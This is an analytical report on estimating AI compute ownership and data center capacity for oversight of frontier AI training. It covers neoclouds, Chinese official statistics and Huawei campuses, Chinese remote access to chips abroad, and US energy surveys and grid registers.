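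Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the share of Chinese companies, and Epoch AI has separate estimates for xAI and for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Subtracting these from the total leaves about a sixth for everyone else:

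| Owner, end of 2025 | AI compute, H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five American hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All others | About 3.4 million | 17% |

At the time, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. About 26 percent of AI compute, or 5.3 million H100e, therefore belonged to neither a hyperscaler nor a frontier developer. The last row is the least certain because it includes the errors from all the other rows. It probably also includes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI leaves out of the Chinese total.

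Epoch AI thinks that "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia chips whose owners it can't identify. Those chips total 3.4 million H100e. If neoclouds own at least half, the other owners, including ordinary companies outside China, universities and government laboratories, together have at most 1.7 million, or 8 to 9 percent of the world total. On-premises sites would then have about a third of the world's data center capacity but less than a tenth of its AI compute.

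Neoclouds may not own so much. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 own less than about 0.85 million H100e, and the rest of the neoclouds' share would have to belong to even smaller firms or to firms in other regions. But even if neoclouds owned none of the 3.4 million, the other owners would have no more than 17 percent.

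CoreWeave's growth shows how quickly a list of important companies can go out of date. At the end of 2022, a few months before Pilz and Heim finished their survey, it had 10 MW of capacity and 17,000 graphics processors, many of them not designed for large AI models. Three years later, it had 850 MW and about 500,000 processors in operation and was probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia's AI chips.

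Ordinary companies can also own enough chips for a very large training run. The carmaker Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100e of training compute at the end of September 2025. If the chips could work together, they could perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, the same assumptions as in the earlier examples. That is slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Tesla uses its chips mainly for self-driving software, and a register limited to cloud companies and AI developers would miss them.

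Government sites are harder to assess. Epoch AI names the US national laboratories as users of large AI clusters but gives no figure for them. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. It covers projects supported by governments outside the United States, though companies appear to own most of them. Nvidia chips that a government buys through a server manufacturer still count in Nvidia's sales figures, so the estimate of the world total may include them even when no public list includes the building that houses them.

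Converted cryptocurrency mines are hard to classify. Some mining companies have refitted sites for AI tenants because a mine already has a large grid connection, which is what AI companies find hardest to get. Some lists of data centers include mines and others exclude them, so a refitted mine can be missing from one list and mislabeled in another.

Epoch AI's ownership data have no separate category for converted crypto mines. The chips there often belong to a tenant, whose total would already include them, so adding an estimate for the mines could count them twice. The potential for conversion is considerable, since crypto mining drew roughly 15 GW worldwide in 2021, about as much as the IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory in late November 2026. But many mines would need better cooling, backup power and network connections before they could host AI hardware.

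### What a landlord knows about its tenants

A colocation landlord knows how many megawatts it has sold and to whom, but the tenant chooses the chips. The landlord may still learn something about them. Pilz and Heim write that most colocation providers also sell pre-installed hardware and do some maintenance, and a tenant that asks for unusually high power and cooling per rack is probably installing AI chips. The landlord probably sees less when a tenant leases a whole building than when it rents a few racks in a shared room. The landlord doesn't need to know what the chips compute in either case.

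Large cloud companies now lease more than 40 percent of their data center capacity, even by Synergy's figures, though in 2023 Pilz and Heim had the impression that they relied almost exclusively on their own buildings. Oracle has said that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on computing equipment because it leases its data centers. Its cloud customers include OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A landlord who knows only that Oracle has leased 100 MW can't tell which of them, if either, uses the chips there.

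Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so one workload can involve a landlord, a neocloud, Microsoft and an AI developer. The landlord knows the address and the power. The neocloud knows which chips it runs but may not know who Microsoft's customer is. The developer knows what it is training, but according to Pilz and Heim, cloud customers usually don't know where the hardware is. To connect a training run to a building, an overseer might need records from all four.

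The user of a site can also change without any construction. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. That is enough for 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, under the same assumptions as before. A register's entries for address, power capacity and chips could all stay the same while control of a frontier-scale cluster passed to a competitor.

The owner of the chips is usually a better source than the landlord. CoreWeave's financial filings show that in 2024 it added 197,000 processors and 290 MW of capacity, or 1.47 kW per processor. Epoch AI's formula for H100s gives 1.45 kW, so with a reliable chip count an overseer could calculate IT power to within a few percent. But CoreWeave's figures are company-wide totals, so an overseer would still have to ask which buildings the processors are in and who rents them.

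Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five frontier developers used in December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of that, nearly all of it rented. A count of the chips that developers own would therefore leave out almost half of the compute these five use.

### How many mid-sized sites equal one frontier campus?

The table shows how many smaller sites would match Colossus 2, with the 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e it had in late November 2026, if they contained nothing but AI hardware and had a PUE of 1.4:

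| Facility power per site | IT power per site | Sites needed with the same mix of chips | Sites needed with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7 MW | About 175 | About 300 |
| 20 MW | 14 MW | About 87 | About 150 |
| 50 MW | 36 MW | About 35 | About 60 |
| 100 MW | 71 MW | About 17 | About 30 |

Pilz and Heim estimated that there were about 400 mid-sized data centers in 2023, so 35 sites of 50 MW would be less than a tenth of them. Mid-sized data centers worldwide have enough capacity to match several frontier campuses, but most of it runs other workloads.

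Epoch AI estimates that it tracks 46 percent of AI compute, which puts an upper limit on the role of small sites. If the untracked compute needs as much power per H100e as the tracked compute, it takes about 18 GW of IT power, equivalent to roughly 500 sites of 50 MW. The uncertainty in the coverage figure alone gives a range of 4 to 37 GW. Small sites account for only part of this, because the untracked compute also includes large sites that Epoch AI has not found, Chinese sites and most sites that opened before 2024.

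Frontier developers also use computing power outside their best-known campuses. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle, out of an estimated total of 1.19 million. Even at SpaceXAI, whose compute is unusually concentrated, the two Memphis sites supplied about 550,000 of the roughly 615,000 H100e it used. Public estimates don't show how much of the remaining compute was in mid-sized buildings.

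Combining 35 mid-sized sites into one training cluster would be hard even if they had enough power in total, because a developer would have to control the AI hardware at all of them and connect them with dedicated fibre. With data parallelism, each connection has to carry the updates for the whole model, so a small site needs almost as much network capacity as a large one but contributes less computing power. A single mid-sized site is a more realistic concern, since even 50 MW is enough for a training run that the California and New York laws cover.

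### Missing buildings and missing compute

On-premises sites cause the largest error in a count of buildings. They may outnumber colocation sites by eight to one, and no one has a list of them. They matter much less for an estimate of frontier training capacity, because most are far too small for frontier training and together they probably have less than a tenth of AI compute. An overseer could look for large exceptions, such as Tesla, in chip sales records instead of searching for every company's server room.

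Counts of colocation buildings are fairly good, but they are little help in identifying who can train a frontier model. An overseer who attributed the computing power in every leased building to its landlord would attribute none of it to OpenAI. If the overseer could fill only one gap, the names of the chip owners and their largest customers at leased sites would be more useful than a complete list of enterprise data centers.

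A register that starts at 100 MW would leave out mid-sized sites, and with them hundreds of buildings and an unknown but possibly substantial amount of AI compute. It would still include the sites most likely to host the largest runs.

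## What is known about data centers in China?

Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate of 140 large data centers included about 33 Chinese ones. They assumed that this number was half what the four big American companies had. They also thought that about 20 percent of the world's data centers of all sizes were in China. They drew mainly on American and European sources and warned that their findings probably don't fully apply to the Chinese market.

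Since then, Chinese authorities have published national totals several times a year, and outside analysts have measured a few individual sites. The official totals use units that are hard to convert into megawatts or H100e, and the measured sites are too few to add up to a national figure.

### What Chinese authorities publish

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Data Administration report the number of "standard racks" in use and the country's computing power in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). They distinguish general from "intelligent" computing power. A draft prospectus on the website of the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) defines general computing power as capacity for routine workloads and intelligent computing power as capacity for AI and related work.

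| Date | Standard racks in use | Intelligent computing power |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 10.85 million | 788 EFLOPS |
| End of 2025 | 13.73 million | 1,590 EFLOPS |
| End of March 2026 | 14.45 million | 1,882 EFLOPS |
| End of June 2026 | Not available | 2,185 EFLOPS |

The first row comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, a People's Daily article by Gu (2025), and the second from a summary of the National Data Administration's annual report by the trade promotion body CCPIT (2026). The March figures come from EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity*, and the June 2026 figure comes from *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, a news report on MIIT's new five-year plan. The plan targets 9,800 EFLOPS and clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips by 2030.

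The authorities also know roughly where the capacity is. More than 80 percent of it was in eight national hubs in March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power had connected 1,370 of the 1,882 EFLOPS. EqualOcean describes the aim as a "single ledger" of the country's computing power. The Chinese government may therefore have much of the information an overseer would want, but the published figures are mostly totals.

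Official counts of sites are rarer. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defence think tank, gives 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers for 2023. MIIT usually classes a site as "large" from 3,000 standard racks and "hyperscale" from 10,000, which is 7.5 MW and 25 MW of IT power at the conventional 2.5 kW per rack. The 633 Chinese sites outnumber the 540 sites above 10 MW that Pilz and Heim estimated for the whole world. Some of the 633 will be below 10 MW, but the figure is another reason to think that the 2023 estimate for mid-sized sites was too low. The figure can't be used to check their estimate of 33 large Chinese sites, because a site with 100 MW of IT power would have 40,000 standard racks and the top official class starts at 10,000.

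### Why racks don't convert cleanly into megawatts

At 2.5 kW each, China's 14.45 million racks would have a total IT capacity of 36 GW. SemiAnalysis estimates the country's operating capacity at about 24 GW, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). That would be about 1.7 kW per rack. The difference may arise because SemiAnalysis leaves out small sites, because many racks hold less equipment than their design allows, or both, but neither figure comes with enough detail to tell.

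The standard rack is an even less useful unit for AI hardware. A single Nvidia server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kW, as much as four standard racks. This causes no error if every local authority converts its cabinets into standard racks by power, but any that count cabinets instead will considerably understate the size of AI sites.

The number of racks is also a poor guide to AI compute. It rose by a third between June 2025 and March 2026, while intelligent computing power more than doubled.

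### Why EFLOPS don't convert cleanly into H100e

Figures in EFLOPS are comparable only if they are for the same numerical precision. The recent figures for intelligent computing power are for 16-bit numbers (FP16), whereas Hanso reports that the national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 was for 32-bit numbers (FP32). A direct comparison would suggest that China's AI hardware alone provided more than twice the target by mid-2025. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set yearly metrics of this kind for 2023 to 2025.

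Figures for general computing power conflict too. A Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a total of 135 EFLOPS for 2020. A little over 40 percent of that was intelligent computing power, which leaves almost 80 EFLOPS for everything else. The Hong Kong prospectus gives 39.6 EFLOPS of general computing power for the same year, about half as much. Differences in number formats or in what was counted could explain the gap.

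The recent figures can at least be converted to H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Most other AI chips in China have the same ratio between the two formats, so 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 corresponds to about 1.6 million H100e. Overlooking the format and dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.8 million.

The official figure's growth is harder to believe than its level. Between June and December 2025, it rose by about 800 EFLOPS, or 0.8 million H100e. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, shipped around 812,000 chips in all of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Even if all of them were Ascend 910Cs, which have about 77 percent of an H100's speed, they would add up to only 0.63 million H100e. The market research firm IDC had projected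 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025).

Imported and smuggled chips, and chips from smaller Chinese manufacturers, could fill part of the gap. But the June figure came from MIIT and the December figure from the National Data Administration, and officials were connecting more sites to their monitoring systems. Some of the increase is probably existing hardware that had not been counted before.

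### Two Huawei campuses

The best public evidence on individual Chinese sites comes from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, cooling estimates and documents, as it does for American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in early November 2026. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023. Three buildings with the dense cooling that AI hardware needs opened in June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth in December and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the campus to 351 MW and 141,000 H100e. Huawei presumably uses the campus's northern zone, which lacks dense cooling, for ordinary computing.

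Chinese public records help with some of this. A local government announced that the fourth building had passed a completion check in September, and the estimated opening date allows three months after that to install the servers.

The 170 MW appears to allow for empty racks, so it is not quite comparable to the IT power of an American site. The first four buildings have cooling for 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's report on the site. Local racks are reportedly about 76 percent occupied, and 76 percent of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI lists for the four buildings. If so, the three open buildings could hold about 225 MW of hardware. Epoch AI compared its estimate with the site's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are roughly compatible with the estimate, but neither would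 settle whether the campus has 170 or 225 MW.

The authorities of the Horinger New Area report 146,000 petaflops (146 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing power across all operators there, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus is 160 EFLOPS in 8-bit operations, or about 80 in 16-bit operations. The 8-bit figure would exceed the official total for the whole area, while the 16-bit figure would be 55 percent of it. The estimate is therefore consistent with the official total if the authorities count 16-bit operations, as the national statistics do.

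In November 2026, Epoch AI nearly halved its compute estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, but left its power estimate almost unchanged. Five days earlier, it had raised the compute estimate to reflect construction progress. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the campus held about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. It now estimates 22,800 of them, along with 33,300 of the weaker Ascend 910B, 33,100 of the newer Ascend 950PR and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. Nvidia slowed the H20 down to comply with US export rules, and it has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed.

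In the same update, Epoch AI lowered its figures for Horinger by only about 8 percent for power and 9 percent for compute. Huawei owns the chips at both campuses and makes most, but not all, of them, so an analyst can't identify the chips from their owner alone.

### Compute per megawatt

The next table compares five Chinese sites with Colossus 2. The figures for the other three Chinese sites come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) and log of updates. The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples: a 90-day run with 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilisation.

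| Site | Main AI chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | IT power needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | 33 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | 39 MW |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | Not given | 118 MW | 48,000 | 410 | 46 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | Ascend chips and Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 | 270 | 69 MW |
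| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | 98 MW |
| Colossus 2, United States | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 16 MW |

For the same power, Horinger has about 40 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, and Zhangbei has 16 percent. The Horinger figure matches a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by Xataka, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese counterparts. This match provides only limited support for the estimate because Epoch AI's compute figures for these sites are based on assumptions about chip efficiency, not measurements.

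Compute per megawatt differs as much among the Chinese sites as it does between the best of them and Colossus 2. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute. A single factor for converting megawatts to compute in China would therefore be wrong for many sites.

The best measure also depends on the purpose of the comparison. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than the H100 at running finished models. H100e greatly understates the inference capacity of a site full of H20s. It is more suitable for judging who can do frontier training, although ChinaTalk doubts whether Chinese chips deliver their advertised speed in practice.

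These sites matter despite their low efficiency. If Huawei used all of Horinger for one training run at 35 percent utilisation, it could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about 100 days. The campus run by VNET, a Chinese data center operator, could do the same in about 70 days. VNET describes the campus as oriented towards large language models and says it handles requests for training. Epoch AI suspects that the chips there belong to ByteDance but calls this speculative.

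A Chinese company can also compensate for inefficient chips by building more data centers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding hardware. Electricity in Ulanqab, another hub in Inner Mongolia, costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the industrial price in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság. At these costs, China could have more large data centers than the United States but much less AI compute.

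Epoch AI expects Huawei's main obstacle to shift from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to lower computing speed per gigabyte of that memory. Nvidia now has access to 73 times as much of the memory as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

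### Announced, empty and idle capacity

The largest figures in news about Chinese data centers often refer to plans. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) gives the planned size of the energy company Envision's Ulanqab campus in its headline, but the first phase has a capacity of 120 MW. Epoch AI estimates 118 MW. Világgazdaság reports that Ulanqab as a whole has 89 data centers in operation or planning and commitments for about 15 GW, but it doesn't separate operating sites from planned ones. The official count of 62 projects in the Horinger New Area also covers every phase of development.

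Chip supply often delays the opening of planned data centers. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Tom's Hardware notes that China can build the shell of a 1 GW site much faster than its manufacturers can make the chips to fill it.

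Completed sites may have too few customers. Under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute, the government has encouraged companies to build in inland regions with cheap power and serve the coastal cities from there. In July 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described high vacancy rates in the programme's clusters and falling prices for their services. It also said the clusters cost an estimated 400 billion yuan a year to run, against a turnover of 150 billion yuan in 2021. That comparison is weak evidence of idle capacity, because the turnover figure predates the programme, which the Atlantic Council says began in 2022.

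The reported 76 percent occupancy in Horinger is more useful, because it is recent and refers to a particular place. Most of the racks were in use, though about a quarter were empty. Local officials say that more than 80 percent of Horinger's computing power serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away. By autumn 2026, the price of renting AI chips in China was rising, and Világgazdaság judged that oversupply was not a serious danger for the time being. Vacancy may well have been a bigger problem in 2024 and 2025 than it is now, and may still be serious at sites with old or unsuitable hardware.

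An occupied rack can also hold idle chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, ChinaTalk's companion article, assumes that only 10 to 30 percent of all the AI chips available to Chinese companies are running at any given time. The rest are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully installed. This range is based on conversations and common estimates in the industry rather than measurements, and it includes chips abroad. It can't be used to determine how much of the idle hardware is in state-backed facilities.

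Empty racks and idle chips have different implications for an overseer. An operator has to buy chips before it can use an empty rack, and buying them can take a long time in China. The operator could assign idle chips to a training run within days if the chips are in the same place and connected by a fast network.

### Compute that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also rent AI chips outside China, where they can use Nvidia hardware that US rules don't allow Nvidia to sell to them. ChinaTalk estimates that this remote access amounts to about 1.03 million H100e, more than any other source of Chinese compute:

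| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips legally bought from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60 to 1.80 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The largest item in ChinaTalk's remote access estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with Oracle. The estimate also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, rented capacity in America and Europe, and an allowance for undiscovered clusters.

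Johor has become a major location for AI data centers. In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed DayOne Nusajaya, a site there with 473 MW of IT power, as the fifth largest in its database. That is more than twice the power of any of the five sites in China described above. In a count by territory, it belongs to Malaysia, regardless of which companies use its chips.

If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, a count of AI compute on Chinese territory misses more than a third of what Chinese companies use. A count by ownership misses most of the same chips, because foreign cloud companies often own them. Only cloud companies' customer records would show who uses these chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should be required to identify their customers. A US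 rule of November 2026 now addresses remote access.

Other estimates of rented compute vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million, and mainly concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true figure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates remote access at 1 million H100e in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

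An overseer should treat a large rented cluster in Malaysia as a possible training site. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communication with China. But if a run takes place entirely at one site in Johor, the chips exchange data with each other and not with China, so the distance to the developer's office hardly matters. A reader of the article raised the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger barrier.

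### China's share of data centers and of AI compute

SemiAnalysis's 24 GW for China compares with 56 GW for the United States. China therefore has 30 percent of the two countries' combined capacity, and a smaller share of the world's. Its share of AI compute is much smaller, and depends on whether the estimate goes by ownership, location or use:

| What is counted | H100e | Share of about 20 million worldwide |
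|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.0 million | 5% |
| In China, from the official figure for the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 8% |
| In China, including smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Used by Chinese companies anywhere (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 14% |

The official figure and ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in China are close despite coming from different methods, which gives some reassurance about the order of magnitude. ChinaTalk's own cross-check also arrived at 2.8 million, but it deserves less weight because it depends on an assumed share of chips in operation. It divided the at least 558,000 H100e needed for Chinese companies' computing work by an assumed share of 20 percent. A share of 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

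Two other published figures look inconsistent with the table. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate from 2025 that China had roughly 15 percent of AI compute and the United States about 70 percent. Epoch AI's later estimate for China, based on chip sales, is 5 percent, though it counts only chips that Chinese companies own. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026. Subtracting the 1 million abroad leaves 3.6 million in China, well above even the roughly 2.2 million that official statistics imply for June 2026.

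China's share of capacity is larger than its share of AI compute partly because its chips do less per megawatt and partly because it uses a smaller share of its capacity for AI. At Horinger's density, 1.8 million H100e would need about 3.8 GW of IT power, or 16 percent of China's 24 GW. The five American hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e would need 12 GW at the density of Colossus 2, and about 21 GW if they were all H100s. That is 21 to 37 percent of American capacity, although some of these chips are in other countries and other American companies own chips that are not counted here.

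Most of China's data center capacity is therefore used for something other than AI. Developers have announced or started building another 50 GW. If Chinese companies could buy or make many more AI chips, they could install some of them in existing buildings after upgrading the cooling, as Alibaba appears to have done at Zhangbei. China's AI compute could then grow quickly while its total data center capacity in megawatts hardly changed.

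## What must data centers report about their power use?

China has connected most of its AI computing power to a national monitoring platform. The United States has nothing comparable, and at the start of December 2026 it had no official count of its data centers. Private operators there face no binding energy standards specific to data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

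Government statisticians and grid regulators in the United States are trying to get better figures on data centers' power use. The statisticians want operators to answer a yearly questionnaire, and the regulators want to know about large users that could disturb the power supply. Neither group is interested in who trains AI models, but their data could help an overseer of frontier training if the data cover the right sites and the overseer is allowed to see them.

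### American surveys from 2018 to 2026

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, first tried to survey data centers in a small pilot within its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. It had trouble identifying sites and persuading operators to take part, and too few responded to produce a national estimate. Many operators keep site details confidential for security and commercial reasons, so they have little reason to answer a voluntary questionnaire.

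In 2024 the agency used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines. Two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and the agency halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The companies objected partly to the speed, so the case doesn't show that a survey with a normal consultation period would also fail.

The agency returned to voluntary pilots on 25 March 2026. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, region (EIA, 2026). It used online questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews in the DC region. The pilots covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling systems. The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters that the first questions also covered backup power and its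 fuels.

Each company had to describe only one of its data centers in the region, so the pilots could test the questions but not produce a regional total. Participation was voluntary because EIA was using a general approval for test surveys that doesn't allow compulsory ones, as it explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA, 2026).

Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory annual survey. In a letter published by Warren's office, they argue that the agency already has the power to require one under a 1974 law, which lets it demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". In April the agency said that it planned a mandatory survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Warren's office, presents this as a requirement already won, but at that point no operator had to report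 anything.

### The proposed annual survey

On 27 November 2026 the agency proposed the survey itself, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which summarises the official notice, it would cover every American data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours, for a total of 12,200 hours. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The agency then needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to start the survey in 2027.

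A threshold of 1 MW is low enough for any plausible AI oversight. A site with 1 MW of IT power would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even with chips as efficient as Google's at Lake Mariner, the most efficient hardware in the earlier examples.

The expected 1,400 responses are consistent with other counts. Guidi and colleagues listed 2,132 American data centers with a median capacity of 4.5 MW, so between about 1,070 and 2,130 of them would be above 1 MW. The number also depends on how the agency defines a facility. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relies on the legal news service JD Supra, says the definition includes separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas for IT equipment, together with their cooling and backup power. It also includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

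If such a campus files one form, it would count as one facility. Buildings a few kilometres apart would probably count separately because they are unlikely to share a cooling system. The agency's count could therefore differ from Epoch AI's even if both had perfect information.

The notice describes the survey's content only as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". It has no itemised list of questions, according to Voltgrid News, and doesn't specify whether operators must answer. The server metrics in the pilots could mean the number of servers, how busy they are, or something else. It is therefore unclear whether the new form will include questions about AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called for separate figures for training and inference, but nothing in the survey's description suggests it will collect them.

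A new question on the type and number of AI chips would be easy to answer for an operator that owns its hardware, because it needs that information anyway. A colocation landlord could find it difficult and might have to ask its tenants. The definition's "marked-off areas" could help if they let a tenant file separately for its own hall, but it is unclear from the published summaries who would file for such a hall.

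The results would also arrive late, because the agency plans to ask in 2027 about the previous year. The largest sites can grow a lot in that time, so an inspector would need newer information about them. An annual survey can still show how many mid-sized sites exist and where electricity demand is growing.

### Who may see an operator's answers

The agency would publish only aggregate figures, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. When a federal agency promises respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics, the law bars it from disclosing a respondent's identifiable answers for any other purpose, including regulation and law enforcement, without that respondent's consent. An official who knowingly breaks this rule can face up to five years in prison.

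This limits an AI overseer more seriously than the missing questions about chips do. Suppose an operator reported that its site had 300 MW of IT power and 200,000 AI chips, and the overseer suspected that someone had trained an unreported model there. The statistical agency would have the evidence but couldn't give it to the overseer or use it to decide whether the operator had broken a rule on AI.

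The overseer could still ask for statistics, such as the number of sites above 100 MW in each region. But if a state has only one or two sites of that size, the agency would have to withhold or combine the figures to avoid identifying the sites. The largest sites, which are the most relevant to frontier training, are therefore the hardest to include in a detailed table.

Congress could change the law or give an AI regulator access to this survey. That would solve the legal problem but might damage the survey. Operators already hesitated when the questions were only about energy. If their answers could lead to an investigation, they would have more reason to resist or to interpret questions in their own favour. A separate duty to report to the regulator would leave the confidentiality promise intact. It would take operators more time, although they could reuse many of the figures.

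### Registers of large grid users

Grid regulators need to know about individual sites, so their records are closer to what an inspector could use. They worry about events such as a brief drop in voltage that makes many data centers switch to backup power at once. The sudden fall in demand can destabilise the wider grid.

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, ordered new rules for these "computational loads". The order went to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's technical standards. NERC was given until the end of 2026 to submit revised standards and a procedure for registering the responsible companies, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further standards, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*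 (2026).

NERC and PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). 商傳媒 reports that NERC's standard would apply to data centers with a load of at least 50 MW and a connection of at least 100 kilovolts. A proposed standard imposes no duties until FERC approves it.

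The same news report says that FERC has already approved a rule requiring utilities to list users of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The report links the rule to PJM. If the register covers only PJM's territory, an overseer couldn't treat it as a national list. It would include Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, but not the Stargate campus in Texas or Colossus 2 in Memphis.

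These thresholds apply to a site's whole electrical load, whereas the statistical survey uses IT capacity. The thresholds would miss some sites just below 50 MW where a developer could train a model that the California and New York laws cover. An off-grid site that generates all its own electricity might not appear in a utility's records.

In June 2026, FERC ordered each grid operator under its authority to explain within 30 days how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. Plans like these can show where big sites are likely to appear, though developers will abandon some projects.

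Form EIA-861, which utilities already file with the Energy Information Administration each year, could be a third source. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026, and 商傳媒 reports that the act requires the agency to add computing sites to the form. The Senate had approved it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, according to IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*.

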